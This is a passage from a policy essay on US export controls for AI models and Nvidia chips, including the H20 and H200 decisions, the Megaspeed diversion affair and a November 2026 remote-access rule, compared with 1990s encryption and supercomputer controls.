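The October draft would do very little of this, because it exempts the two kinds of access that most foreign customers use. Cyber ability could be an exception. If officials decided that the ban on malicious-code technology covers general models able to write attack code, Z.ai might be unable to publish the successor to GLM-5.3. That would protect American hospitals and banks better than any control the US government could impose on American companies. But it is unclear from the ministry's explanation whether the ban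 covers general models, and the automatic licence for open-source releases suggests that it does not.

Such a convergence would give third countries a stronger case for building their own models, because either supplier could cut them off and they would be less able to play one against the other. China seems aware of this, and promises members of its World AI Cooperation Organization easier exports and extra help with capacity-building, shared technology and joint rules. A country in the middle tier of the old AI Diffusion Rule, such as India or Brazil, might find that promise more attractive than an American framework it can't read. But the promise is vague, and a Chinese official could withdraw it as easily as Lutnick could send another letter.

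For now these countries can wait and see. Published weights stay on their servers whatever Beijing decides later, so a Chinese restriction would hurt them gradually, as the models they hold fall behind. Losing hosted access to American models would hurt them the same day. An American restriction therefore gives them a stronger reason to become independent, even though China's draft controls more on paper.

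### Whether denial speeds up rivals

Critics of export controls often argue that denying rivals access makes them work harder. Britain's institute did find that the cyber gap had narrowed. It was 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2.

The timing of that narrowing weakens the argument, because Z.ai had built GLM-5.2 before the order. The general gap had narrowed even earlier. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which tracks 324 open models, it peaked near 10 months in December 2024 and had fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release, which is within that range, and Barry's figure of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 is no smaller than the British figure for its predecessor. So far there is no sign that Chinese developers sped up after June.

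Chinese developers were already investing heavily. In March the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) described China's open models as part of a strategy for industrial dominance. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow, told a House committee in April that China was pursuing AI at every level, from chips and computing power to models and applications. By June, *Red Lines* (2026) counted at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. These companies compete with one another as well as with OpenAI and Anthropic, which gives them reason to move quickly even without an American order.

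Chinese military buyers had reasons besides US restrictions not to depend on American models. A People's Liberation Army tender in July required DeepSeek for a cyber training facility, and another military project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet, IANS reported. Hosted American models can't run on such a network, so restricting access to them doesn't affect that project.

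However, six months is too short to settle the matter. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by further training Kimi K3, released in July, so even the best open-weight model of December depends largely on work that began before the order could have had much influence. If denial of access persuaded Chinese firms or their backers to spend more, the effect should start to show in models released during 2027. The critics' case would be stronger if the lag fell well below two months without a slowdown at the American laboratories.

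The critics have a better case about allies. China was going to compete with American AI whatever Washington did, but Canada and the European Union were customers at their own request. Their spending before June shows that they already wanted some independence, but it doesn't show that they would have paid for a full replacement. New funding for domestic models after the order, or a rule that public bodies must keep a downloadable fallback, would be evidence that denying access is turning customers into competitors. Guaranteeing these allies a place at the trusted-partner stage would do Washington much less harm than a new rival would, and American officials control that decision, unlike the pace of Chinese laboratories.

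## Pressure in Washington to loosen controls, and the case of AI chips

Officials may open a stage early because an American company asks them to, even when foreign competitors pose no threat. Most lobbying over AI models is recent and private, so it is hard to study, but AI chips have a longer record. Since October 2022 the US government has tightened, loosened and again tightened its limits on selling these chips to China, and Nvidia, which designs most of them, has told investors how much several of the changes cost.

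### Why sellers get exceptions

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake tend to out-lobby large groups whose members each have a little. Suppose a control costs one company $500 million in sales and removes a 5 per cent chance of a cyberattack that would do $10 billion of damage. The expected benefit is also $500 million, but spread over 340 million Americans it comes to about $1.50 each, which is too little for anyone to hire a lobbyist.

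The company can also show its loss in its next quarterly accounts, while nobody can point to an attack that the control prevented. Officials who allow the sale look sensible if nothing bad happens, even if they were just lucky.

Licensing officials have a reason to resist pressure to loosen controls, because Congress will blame them for a sale that goes badly, while only the seller will complain about a delay. A company therefore has reason to bypass them and appeal to the president, who can take credit for a deal.

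An official who can grant a licence can also ask for something in return. When Commerce lifted its June order on Anthropic's models, it got security commitments, and a bargain like that may make everyone safer. But officials can just as easily ask for money, or use the licence to win a concession from another government, and companies then learn to treat a refusal as negotiable.

### The 2022 controls and their revisions

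In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences for certain advanced chips bound for China (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). The administration's own security officials had pushed for the rule to keep the chips out of Chinese military and supercomputing projects. Weeks earlier, officials had told Nvidia that it needed licences to sell its best chips to China, and the company had warned investors that it could lose $400 million of sales in one quarter.

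The rule covered only chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia soon had a version with the same processing power but a slower connection. BIS closed this gap a year later by dropping the test of connection speed. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much less processing power but plenty of fast memory, making it good at running trained models. In December 2024, BIS restricted exports of the memory itself, but not of the H20.

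Morrison Foerster describes BIS as expanding the controls "in fits and starts". Until this point, Nvidia had kept much of its Chinese business by redesigning chips, without needing special treatment.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

The Trump administration told Nvidia in April 2025 that it needed a licence for the H20 too, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Members of Congress from both parties had been asking for this since DeepSeek released R1 in January. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use.

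Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump in July, and within days the company announced that officials had promised it licences. Lutnick linked the change to an agreement with China over rare-earth magnets. He also argued that selling China lesser chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales. Trump said he had asked for 20 per cent and Huang had negotiated it down to 15.

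The payment is hard to defend as a security measure. If the H20 was too dangerous to sell in April, paying the government 15 per cent of the price did not make it safer. The best defence is that the chip had been weak enough to sell all along and the government got something for allowing it, but then the original ban looks like a mistake or a way to create something to trade. The government earned very little from the payment anyway, because the Chinese authorities discouraged their companies from buying the H20.

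### The H200 sales

In December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the United States. By BIS's measure of processing power, the H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20, which the administration had banned eight months earlier. The administration still held back Blackwell, Nvidia's newest line.

The decision followed a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, and months of lobbying by Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Huang has publicly defended such sales as good for the United States as well as Nvidia. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him telling a podcaster that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country".

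In January 2026, BIS put the decision into a rule that lets officials consider applications to export H200s and similar chips case by case. The payment took the form of an import tariff, so Nvidia had to bring the chips, which are made in Taiwan, into the United States on their way to China. The government probably chose a tariff because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

Officials approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, even though both are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military ties. In the quarter ending 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China. A 25 per cent tariff on that amount would bring in $600 million, which is trivial in a federal budget of several trillion dollars. The money probably matters more as something the president can cite, but it also gives the government a stake in sales it is supposed to police.

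Beijing then limited the trade, because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. AsiaOne reports that around 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong in November, pending Chinese permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000. On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China. Technopolis News connects the halt with Huang's departure and a new American rule, but the backlog in Hong Kong would have been reason enough to stop.

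### The chip-diversion affair

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from Nvidia chips, bought more than $4.8 billion worth of them in roughly two years, according to *The powerful figures caught up in the Nvidia scandal* (Bragg, 2026). US officials suspect that some of the chips went on to China.

In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. They said that in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean officials, after which the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation. The Justice Department had announced no charges by the start of December 2026.

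Accounts differ on whether Nvidia's influence slowed the case. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that relies largely on unnamed officials. *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (Public Trust Tracker, 2026) gives a longer chronology that is less damning than that headline. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel emailed BIS staff, saying that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given the company permission to contact them. The staff declined a meeting and sent the emails to Kessler, who told them within hours to proceed "strictly by the book". Commerce paused its work later that year at the Justice Department's request, and nothing in the chronology shows that Nvidia's email caused the pause.

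A broader and more worrying allegation comes from CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), which reports that Commerce investigators turned to the FBI because, as one source put it, smuggling cases "died inside Commerce". The two departments point out that prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under Trump. Those charges show real enforcement, but they don't rebut the allegation, since a case that Commerce dropped would never reach a prosecutor. Trump, while defending Lutnick over Megaspeed, said that he "might have delayed it".

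The case became a scandal in autumn 2026, when newspapers reported that Huang had had a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told senators that he never gave her confidential information and did not believe that she was a spy or that Megaspeed was diverting chips. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

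Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia reinstated him before the end of the month. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), Trump phoned him twice while he was out of the job, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about taking him back. Few companies that need export licences have such senior political support.

Congress pushed the other way. Three Republican committee chairs in the House asked Huang for a closed briefing, and the Senate Banking Committee questioned him in public on 3 December. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asking how Huang had spent years putting security at risk for profit and "why our government let him do that". Republicans were just as hard on him. Senator Katie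 Britt of Alabama called it "totally unacceptable" when Huang argued that American companies should be free to sell older chips abroad if the government permits it. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

Huang acknowledged at the hearing that smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China. The company has created a board committee on export controls and hired staff for new compliance jobs. It has also built software that helps locate its chips, though he conceded that some customers and countries may refuse to use it. He also said Nvidia struggles to identify the end users of its chips because they are not its customers. Anthropic has the same problem with people who use its models through another company's software.

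### The rule of November 2026

Four days after Huang resigned, BIS issued its rule on remote access and on chip exports to five more countries. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

The scandal probably influenced the timing more than the idea. The House had already voted in January to give Commerce power over remote access, and Morrison Foerster says lawyers and companies had generally expected some of the changes. The official reason was that Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they could not legally import.

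The licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese companies applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 of them. That is low, given that several Chinese companies had legally bought some 10,000 each. Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer over several sites, because BIS counts linked data centres together. Operators already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

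No one has published a reliable figure for what the rule will cost sellers, but a single customer in the region, Megaspeed, made $4.8 billion of purchases. American cloud companies benefit from the rule because it exempts American-owned firms, so their data centres in Malaysia do not need a licence that local competitors do. Officials may have included the exemption because they trust American owners more, and there is no public evidence that the cloud companies asked for it.

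The rule's authorship was also unusual. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told reporters three days before its release that "Commerce has the pen". *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Other parts of the administration seem to have taken over the decision because they no longer trusted Commerce to make it, or at least because they wanted Congress to see that Commerce had not made it alone.

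Tightening the controls also gave officials more to bargain with. BIS will judge licence applications from data centres case by case, and the commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. A government in South-East Asia that wants to stay off the list, or get off it, now has a reason to offer Washington something.

### Pressure in both directions

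Controls loosened when a seller could talk to the president and tightened after a shock that caught Congress's attention. Huang's lobbying came before both relaxations of 2025. DeepSeek's R1 came before the H20 ban, and the Megaspeed affair before the November rule.

However, this pattern rests on a handful of decisions, and access can't fully explain it. Huang was already in touch with the administration when it banned the H20, and Trump was still defending Huang days before the November rule. Both relaxations also came during trade talks with China, so Trump may have been making a concession to Xi more than doing Nvidia a favour. Access probably gets a seller a hearing, and the seller then wins when the president has another reason to say yes. The 2022 controls came from officials with a strategy, not from Congress or a scandal.

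White House spokesman Matthew Middleton told Newsweek that the administration had been "very consistent" in keeping the most advanced chips out of Chinese hands. This is defensible if "most advanced" means only Nvidia's newest line. But it does not help a company planning a data centre, because the status of the H20 changed twice in four months.

Washington could reverse controls on a frontier model in the same way, and faster. Anthropic waited 18 days for a reversal, compared with Nvidia's three months for the H20. But a developer is at some disadvantage as a lobbyist, because a foreign government has little reason to offer rare-earth magnets for access to a model it can nearly match with free weights. Officials can restrict hosted access again after another scare, so an unwise exception for a model does less lasting harm than one that has already put 10,000 chips in Shenzhen, unless customers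 have used the access to copy the model.

### Promotion against denial

Lobbyists have room to argue for looser controls partly because the government wants both to spread American AI technology and to restrict access to it. In July 2025 Trump signed an order creating the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications for foreign buyers. The government supports the packages it selects with diplomacy and finance, but they must still comply with export controls. When BIS announced the November rule, it promised both to promote the worldwide adoption of American technology and to stop people from exploiting the sensitive parts of it.

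Selling widely gives Washington influence it would not otherwise have. The November rule can impose obligations on a data centre in Jakarta only because the chips there depend on American technology. If the centre had bought Chinese chips, BIS could do nothing about its customers. Similarly, an American provider can close a foreign criminal's account but cannot stop a criminal who has downloaded Chinese weights from using them. Sales also pay for the research that keeps American companies ahead. Huang told the Senate that the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure uses American technology.

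The case for denial is that some abilities are too dangerous to trade for influence. A country that has trained a strong cyberattack model on American chips keeps the model even if its chip supply is later cut off. Chips are also scarce, so each one that goes to a Chinese laboratory is one an American laboratory could have used. Dependence gives Washington influence only if the customer cannot end it. Beijing accepted a few tens of thousands of H200s but limited the rest to make room for its own industry, so it got useful computing power without becoming dependent.

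Each argument is strongest for different customers. Promotion makes good sense for a bank in Toronto, which has little reason to become a rival or give up its American supplier. It makes much less sense for China's largest technology companies, whose government is openly trying to replace American chips. Customers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia are harder to judge, because the chips they buy may be used in a friendly country or sent on to China. Staged approval could in principle separate these customers by admitting the trustworthy ones early. But officials would need to know which ones to trust, and a company's standing with Nvidia may not be enough to tell them, since Megaspeed was an official Nvidia partner.

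### Published rules or official discretion

After the House members' letter in June about the order on Anthropic's models, five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Adam Schiff, wrote to senior administration officials on 3 August about the coming review framework. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* reports that the senators asked for public, technically grounded criteria and an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They asked which agencies would decide that a model is a security risk, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal or fix the problem. They also warned that unpredictable limits could push businesses and governments towards Chinese models.

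The companies had more influence over the framework than the public did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google read a draft and sent the White House joint comments, according to a Politico report cited by Campus Technology. They asked to keep running A/B tests without government interference, and the White House agreed. In these tests, a developer shows different versions of a model to different users and compares the results. The request is reasonable, since a developer could hardly work if every trial version needed a review. But a trial with millions of users looks much like a release, and outsiders cannot check how the framework distinguishes the two.

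Fixed rules resist this kind of pressure better than discretion does. If a published rule sets a limit of 12 million units, an official can't quietly let one company have 20 million, and its competitors will complain if he tries. An official who judges each case individually can always find a reason to approve a friend's application. Fixed rules also save companies money, because a firm that knows its application will fail doesn't spend six months lobbying.

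Published rules do not stop a president who is determined to loosen a control. BIS allowed the H200 sales through a properly published rule. But people could read that rule, object to it and question Huang about it at a hearing, which they can't do with a classified benchmark or a private letter.

The usual objection to fixed rules is that they go out of date, as the first chip controls did. Nvidia designed around the 2022 limits almost at once, and BIS took a year to respond. Developers release models every few months, so a threshold that took a year to correct would miss several generations. A precise public test is also easier to game than a secret one.

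Officials can write a rule that loosens automatically, as the AI Diffusion Rule did by tying its limit to the best open-weight model, so nobody would have had to lobby to raise it. A review framework could similarly drop a restriction on a model once a freely available one reaches the same score on a cyber test. The score could stay secret if an independent body confirmed the comparison. Because this mechanism can only loosen a rule, officials would still need discretion to act on a new danger. Each restriction they imposed using that discretion could end after, say, 60 days unless they published a reason to renew it. Companies would then have less reason to ask for favours.

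## Encryption and supercomputers: controls overtaken by foreign supply and rising performance

In the 1990s the US government set numerical limits on exports of encryption software and supercomputers. It abandoned most of the encryption limits in 2000, and by 2002 it had raised the supercomputer limit almost a thousandfold. The former export-control official William Reinsch cites both as precedents for the problems with controls on AI models. But foreign competitors did much more to undo the encryption limits than the supercomputer limits.

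### The 40-bit limit

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, and its length in bits determines how many keys an eavesdropper might have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and every extra bit doubles the total.

Until late 1996, American law treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed State Department approval to export it. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains why they preferred to deal with the Commerce Department. The State Department had no deadline for its decisions, and courts could not review its refusals. Commerce had to decide within 120 days and consider whether similar products were available abroad. After a 1992 agreement with the software industry, mass-market programs with 40-bit keys could move to Commerce's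 list, where the government reviewed each product only once.

The study committee found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. Senior intelligence officials wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption and did not expect to hold it back forever, so by their standard a limit that worked for a few years was not a failure. Licensing also showed them what companies were building.

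Amateurs could soon break a 40-bit key. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to find the key protecting a test order to Netscape's online shop in eight days. The following January, a student at MIT did the same, also in eight days, with one $83,000 graphics computer. Trying every 40-bit key would have taken that machine about 15 days, and trying every 56-bit key about 2,750 years.

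The limit also weakened encryption inside the United States, where the law allowed any strength. Netscape sold a browser with strong encryption in American shops, but its downloadable version had 40-bit encryption because foreigners could download it too. Most Americans used the download because it was more convenient. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 with a 40-bit module worldwide, and the National Research Council expected that many American users would never replace it. Companies could have made separate versions for home and abroad, but they would have had to market and support both, which cost more than writing them.

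Officials made exceptions for customers they trusted, much as they later did with partners for AI models. Banks and foreign subsidiaries of American companies could usually get stronger encryption. Much of this practice was unwritten, and a seller often couldn't find out in advance whether a foreign customer counted as American-controlled. One multinational had trouble getting encryption to its support offices in China because a Chinese company owned the site. Intruders then broke in and apparently copied the multinational's computer files.

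### Stronger encryption in return for keys

The US government tried several times to allow stronger encryption on condition that officials could still read the messages. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with 80-bit keys while two government agencies each kept half of the key needed to decrypt them. Few people outside government bought one, and foreign customers had an obvious reason not to, since US officials would be able to decrypt their calls.

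In late 1996 the administration moved export control of non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, a company could then export 56-bit products without key recovery until 1 January 1999 if it submitted a plan for developing and selling products with it. Key recovery allows someone other than the user to retrieve the key. Products that already had it could use keys of any length after a single review.

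Like the chip deals with Nvidia, this let companies sell in return for something the government wanted. But key recovery made American encryption less attractive to its intended customers, while Nvidia's payments did not make its chips any worse. A government advisory panel reported in 1998 that foreign governments and competitors were telling buyers that all American encryption had a back door.

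The 56-bit concession also lost much of its value before it expired. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, used a purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in under three days.

### The foreign products

Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) produced the best count of foreign alternatives in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, a survey by George Washington University and a security company. They found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. Of these, 139 came from Britain and 104 from Germany. At least 167 used an algorithm stronger than the 56-bit American standard.

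Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that opposed the controls, paid for part of the survey. The surveyors found most new products by searching the web, so some of the increase may come from better searching. Mexico's total, for example, rose from one to six because the surveyors discovered five products from a single company.

A count of products doesn't show how many people bought them or how well they worked. The National Research Council examined brochures from an earlier version of the survey and found many basic flaws in the products, including a British one that accepted a key of one character. It had no reason to think that specialist American products were better on average. The American advantage was in general software with built-in encryption, such as browsers. Few foreign companies sold anything comparable, and the United States made more than half of the world's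 information technology sales.

For those reasons, the committee concluded in 1996 that the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad. It could not say by how much, because few Americans used encryption either, even though it was legal for them to do so.

Online commerce then gave foreign companies a much better reason to supply strong encryption. Hoffman and colleagues cite the advisory panel's account of Brokat, a German company founded in 1994. German banks wanted stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, and Brokat supplied it. By 1998 it had 250 employees and half of the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, so the American companies had lost the chance to sell banking software as well as encryption.

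Other foreign companies strengthened the encryption of American products. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a program that encrypted web traffic from a 40-bit browser with a 128-bit key. An American browser maker such as Netscape could then keep its customer, but the export limit no longer made the customer's messages easier to decrypt.

### Why the encryption limits ended

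On 16 September 1999 the administration announced that it would simplify encryption exports, and it published the new rules on 14 January 2000. The *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) from the Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS, lists the remaining controls. The government would review products before sale, companies would report some exports afterwards, and exports of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces could still require a licence.

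The limits had always been easy to evade because anyone could carry a program abroad on a disk or download it, and a single copy could supply a whole country. The government knew this when it set the limits, and they still had some effect because companies wanted products that a reputable supplier would support. Keys of 40 and then 56 bits became too weak because computing got cheaper, but officials could have responded by allowing longer keys.

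Courts added to the pressure. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 over the rule that he needed a licence to publish its source code. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him, holding that such code could be protected speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. The government therefore risked losing control over published source code. But the court withdrew the decision on 30 September to rehear the case, two weeks after the administration announced the new policy. The January rules then lifted the licence requirement for most published source code, and no final ruling settled the constitutional question.

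Industry was lobbying Congress at the same time. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that a House and a Senate encryption bill got through committee in 1999 but went no further. Foreign supply probably mattered most, because it gave lobbyists an argument that officials could not easily answer. By then a German bank could buy 128-bit encryption from a German company, so stopping an American company from selling it achieved very little.

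### The review that survived

A much lighter version of the encryption review still exists. Under section 740.17 of the EAR, a company can classify many ordinary products itself and send the government a yearly list. For more sensitive products, such as encryption chips and developers' toolkits, it files a classification request with a technical description. It can sell to customers in closely allied countries as soon as it files, and to most other customers 30 days later. BIS can pause the 30-day wait if it needs more information. Sales of some powerful network equipment to foreign governments still need a licence.

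Companies have put up with this review for a quarter of a century because the burden is small. A company may export once 30 days have passed, even if officials haven't responded, and it can file the request while it is still preparing the launch. Officials review the product only once and leave the company to find its own customers. The new AI review also allows 30 days, but when officials applied it to GPT-5.6, they also took part in choosing who could use the model.

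Foreign competition is also less of a problem because many other countries have agreed to control the same kinds of encryption. The government still gets part of what intelligence officials wanted in 1996, a technical description of the product before it spreads. The review has lasted partly because it is no longer used to keep strong encryption from ordinary foreign customers. An AI review meant only to inspect models could closely copy the encryption review, but one meant to keep a dangerous ability from foreigners for two months would need more than a filing requirement.

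### Testing whether a supercomputer is controllable

The supercomputer controls began in 1984, when the United States and Japan, the two main producers, agreed to coordinate exports of the ten or so fastest computers. In 1991 they replaced this list with a threshold of 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), a rough measure of processing speed.

Ordinary computers soon reached the performance limit set by supercomputer export controls. When Bill Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee challenged him to raise the limit because the company was now building workstations that exceeded it.

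The Commerce and Defense Departments sponsored a study to find a better threshold. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) argued that a control makes sense only if important military tasks need a supercomputer, hostile countries have the skill to use one for those tasks, and officials can in practice control the machines.

They tested the last condition by asking how hard a type of computer is to track. Cray, an American supercomputer maker, sold its largest machines directly and in small numbers, and its staff helped to install and run them. Workstations were smaller, and manufacturers sold many more of them, often through dealers, so no single company knew where they all ended up. Some were also easy to upgrade, so a buyer could import a modest machine and add processors later.

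The lowest sensible threshold for export controls was the performance of the most powerful computer that officials could not keep track of. Goodman and his co-authors put this at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. The threshold could also rise if a hostile country's own computers were faster than those it could import.

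The threshold could sensibly be no higher than the computing power needed for the military tasks it was meant to prevent. Some research tasks, such as weapons design, needed at least 7,000 MTOPS, and some military operations, including defence against anti-ship missiles, needed about 10,000. In 1995, a threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 would have kept suitable computers from countries that wanted to do any of this work. But the study forecast that by 1997 those countries could get a 7,500 MTOPS machine despite export controls. The computing needed for a given task also tends to fall as programmers improve their methods, which further narrowed the range of workable thresholds. The study recommended reviewing the threshold at least once a year.

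### The tiers and the rising thresholds

The administration used the study when it revised the controls in October 1995. The new rules divided countries into four tiers, as the AI Diffusion Rule later divided them into three. Exports to tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence for any computer. Tier 2, which included South America and much of South-East Asia, had a threshold of 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, had a lower threshold for military buyers than for civilian ones. The rules practically banned exports to tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea.

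| Announced | Threshold in MTOPS | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| 1993 | 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | Tier 3 civilian buyers (2,000 for military buyers) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Tier 3 civilian buyers (6,500 for military buyers) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Tier 3 civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Tier 3 |
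| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Tier 3 |

Most of these figures come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a briefing for Congress. It also reports that a typical new desktop computer in 2004 scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1995 threshold, many Chinese families would have needed a US licence to buy one.

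Civilian buyers were hard to tell from military ones. Russia got 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory by evading the licence requirement. The United States demanded them back, but after two years of negotiation it accepted their move to a commercial computing centre in the same town. A Chinese military research institute got a Sun Microsystems computer through a Hong Kong distributor, but China returned it.

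Congress responded in 1997 by requiring exporters to notify Commerce before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. Otherwise, the sale could go ahead. The law also required officials to check on the computers after delivery. The president could raise the notification threshold only after sending Congress a justification and waiting six months.

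This slowed the increases but did not stop them, and Presidents Clinton and Bush announced five between July 1999 and January 2002. By early 2002 officials still had more than 700 checks to do in China, where the government decided when they could visit. Even so, the House voted 217 to 207 in May 2003 against repealing the law.

### Why the thresholds kept rising

Foreign supply is a poor explanation for the first big increase. GAO's *Export Controls*, testimony from Congress's audit office based on a 1998 report, found that American manufacturers had reported no sales lost to foreign rivals in tier 3 countries. Those countries could not freely buy a computer above 2,000 MTOPS from non-American suppliers. Russia, China and India had built their own, but GAO considered those machines limited.

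India's case gives some support to the idea that denying access encourages rivals. Its weather bureau had a Cray, but the conditions on the sale kept other scientists from using it. Indian engineers built their own supercomputer in 1992, partly because of those conditions and partly because foreign machines were expensive. They used 64 processors that anyone could buy, and sold later models to Canada, Germany and Russia, among others.

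Rising performance explains much more of why the supercomputer controls failed. A threshold of 195 MTOPS would eventually have covered nearly every office computer, so officials had to raise it or require a license for each one. Cheap processors also let countries link ordinary computers into clusters that could do some of a supercomputer's work. GAO reported in December 2000 that clustering had made the controls ineffective at denying countries of concern computing power for military uses.

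That doesn't justify every increase. GAO criticised the Stanford study for offering too little evidence that the computers were uncontrollable, and McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that neither law nor regulation defined "uncontrollable". A 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded that the controls were still viable, "although much weaker than in the past". It had become difficult to find a military task that was extremely important, attractive to a hostile country and impossible without a computer that could still be controlled.

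Lobbying played a larger part in the January 2002 increase. A computer industry coalition asked for it, and the president predicted in a report to Congress that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available within months. For *Export Controls* (2002), GAO checked with the ten manufacturers named in the president's report and found that only one was making such a server and several had no plans to. Commerce had not formally assessed foreign availability because, officials said, industry had made its case informally.

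The commercial need was small as well. In 2001 Commerce had received only 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and it approved 15. Japan, the other main exporter, sold none in that class to China, Russia or India that year. The State Department defended the increase by arguing that clusters made control impossible. But a Defense Department analysis had found a few months earlier that a cluster was not as good as a single powerful machine, and experts told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. State's argument was reasonable for the long run, but it did not show that the threshold had to more than double that January.

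America's partners caught up about eleven months later, in December 2002, when they agreed to raise their threshold from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. A year after that, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) announced that computers up to 190,000 MTOPS no longer needed a licence except for export to embargoed and sanctioned countries.

By then few people defended MTOPS. It left out a computer's memory and mostly left out how fast its processors exchanged data, so two machines with the same score could perform very differently on a real task. In December 2005 the partner countries agreed on a new score, adjusted peak performance, which counts high-precision additions and multiplications. The United States adopted it in 2006. Critics said the change replaced one measure of speed with another and did nothing about clusters.

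Better and cheaper hardware, rather than a court case or an easily copied product, made increases in the supercomputer thresholds unavoidable. Industry then persuaded officials to make some of the increases early. The threat of foreign competition was enough to persuade them, even when no foreign competitor had taken a sale. This makes the instability argument somewhat stronger than its supporters claim, because officials can loosen a control before a real substitute exists.

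### How hosted models compare

The controllability test applies fairly well to AI models if the best open-weight model replaces the most powerful computer that officials can't track. Restricting a hosted model is useful only for tasks that it can do and the open-weight model can't. For building cyberattacks, the open-weight GLM-5.3 closed most of that gap about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The yearly review that Goodman and his co-authors recommended for supercomputers would have come far too late.

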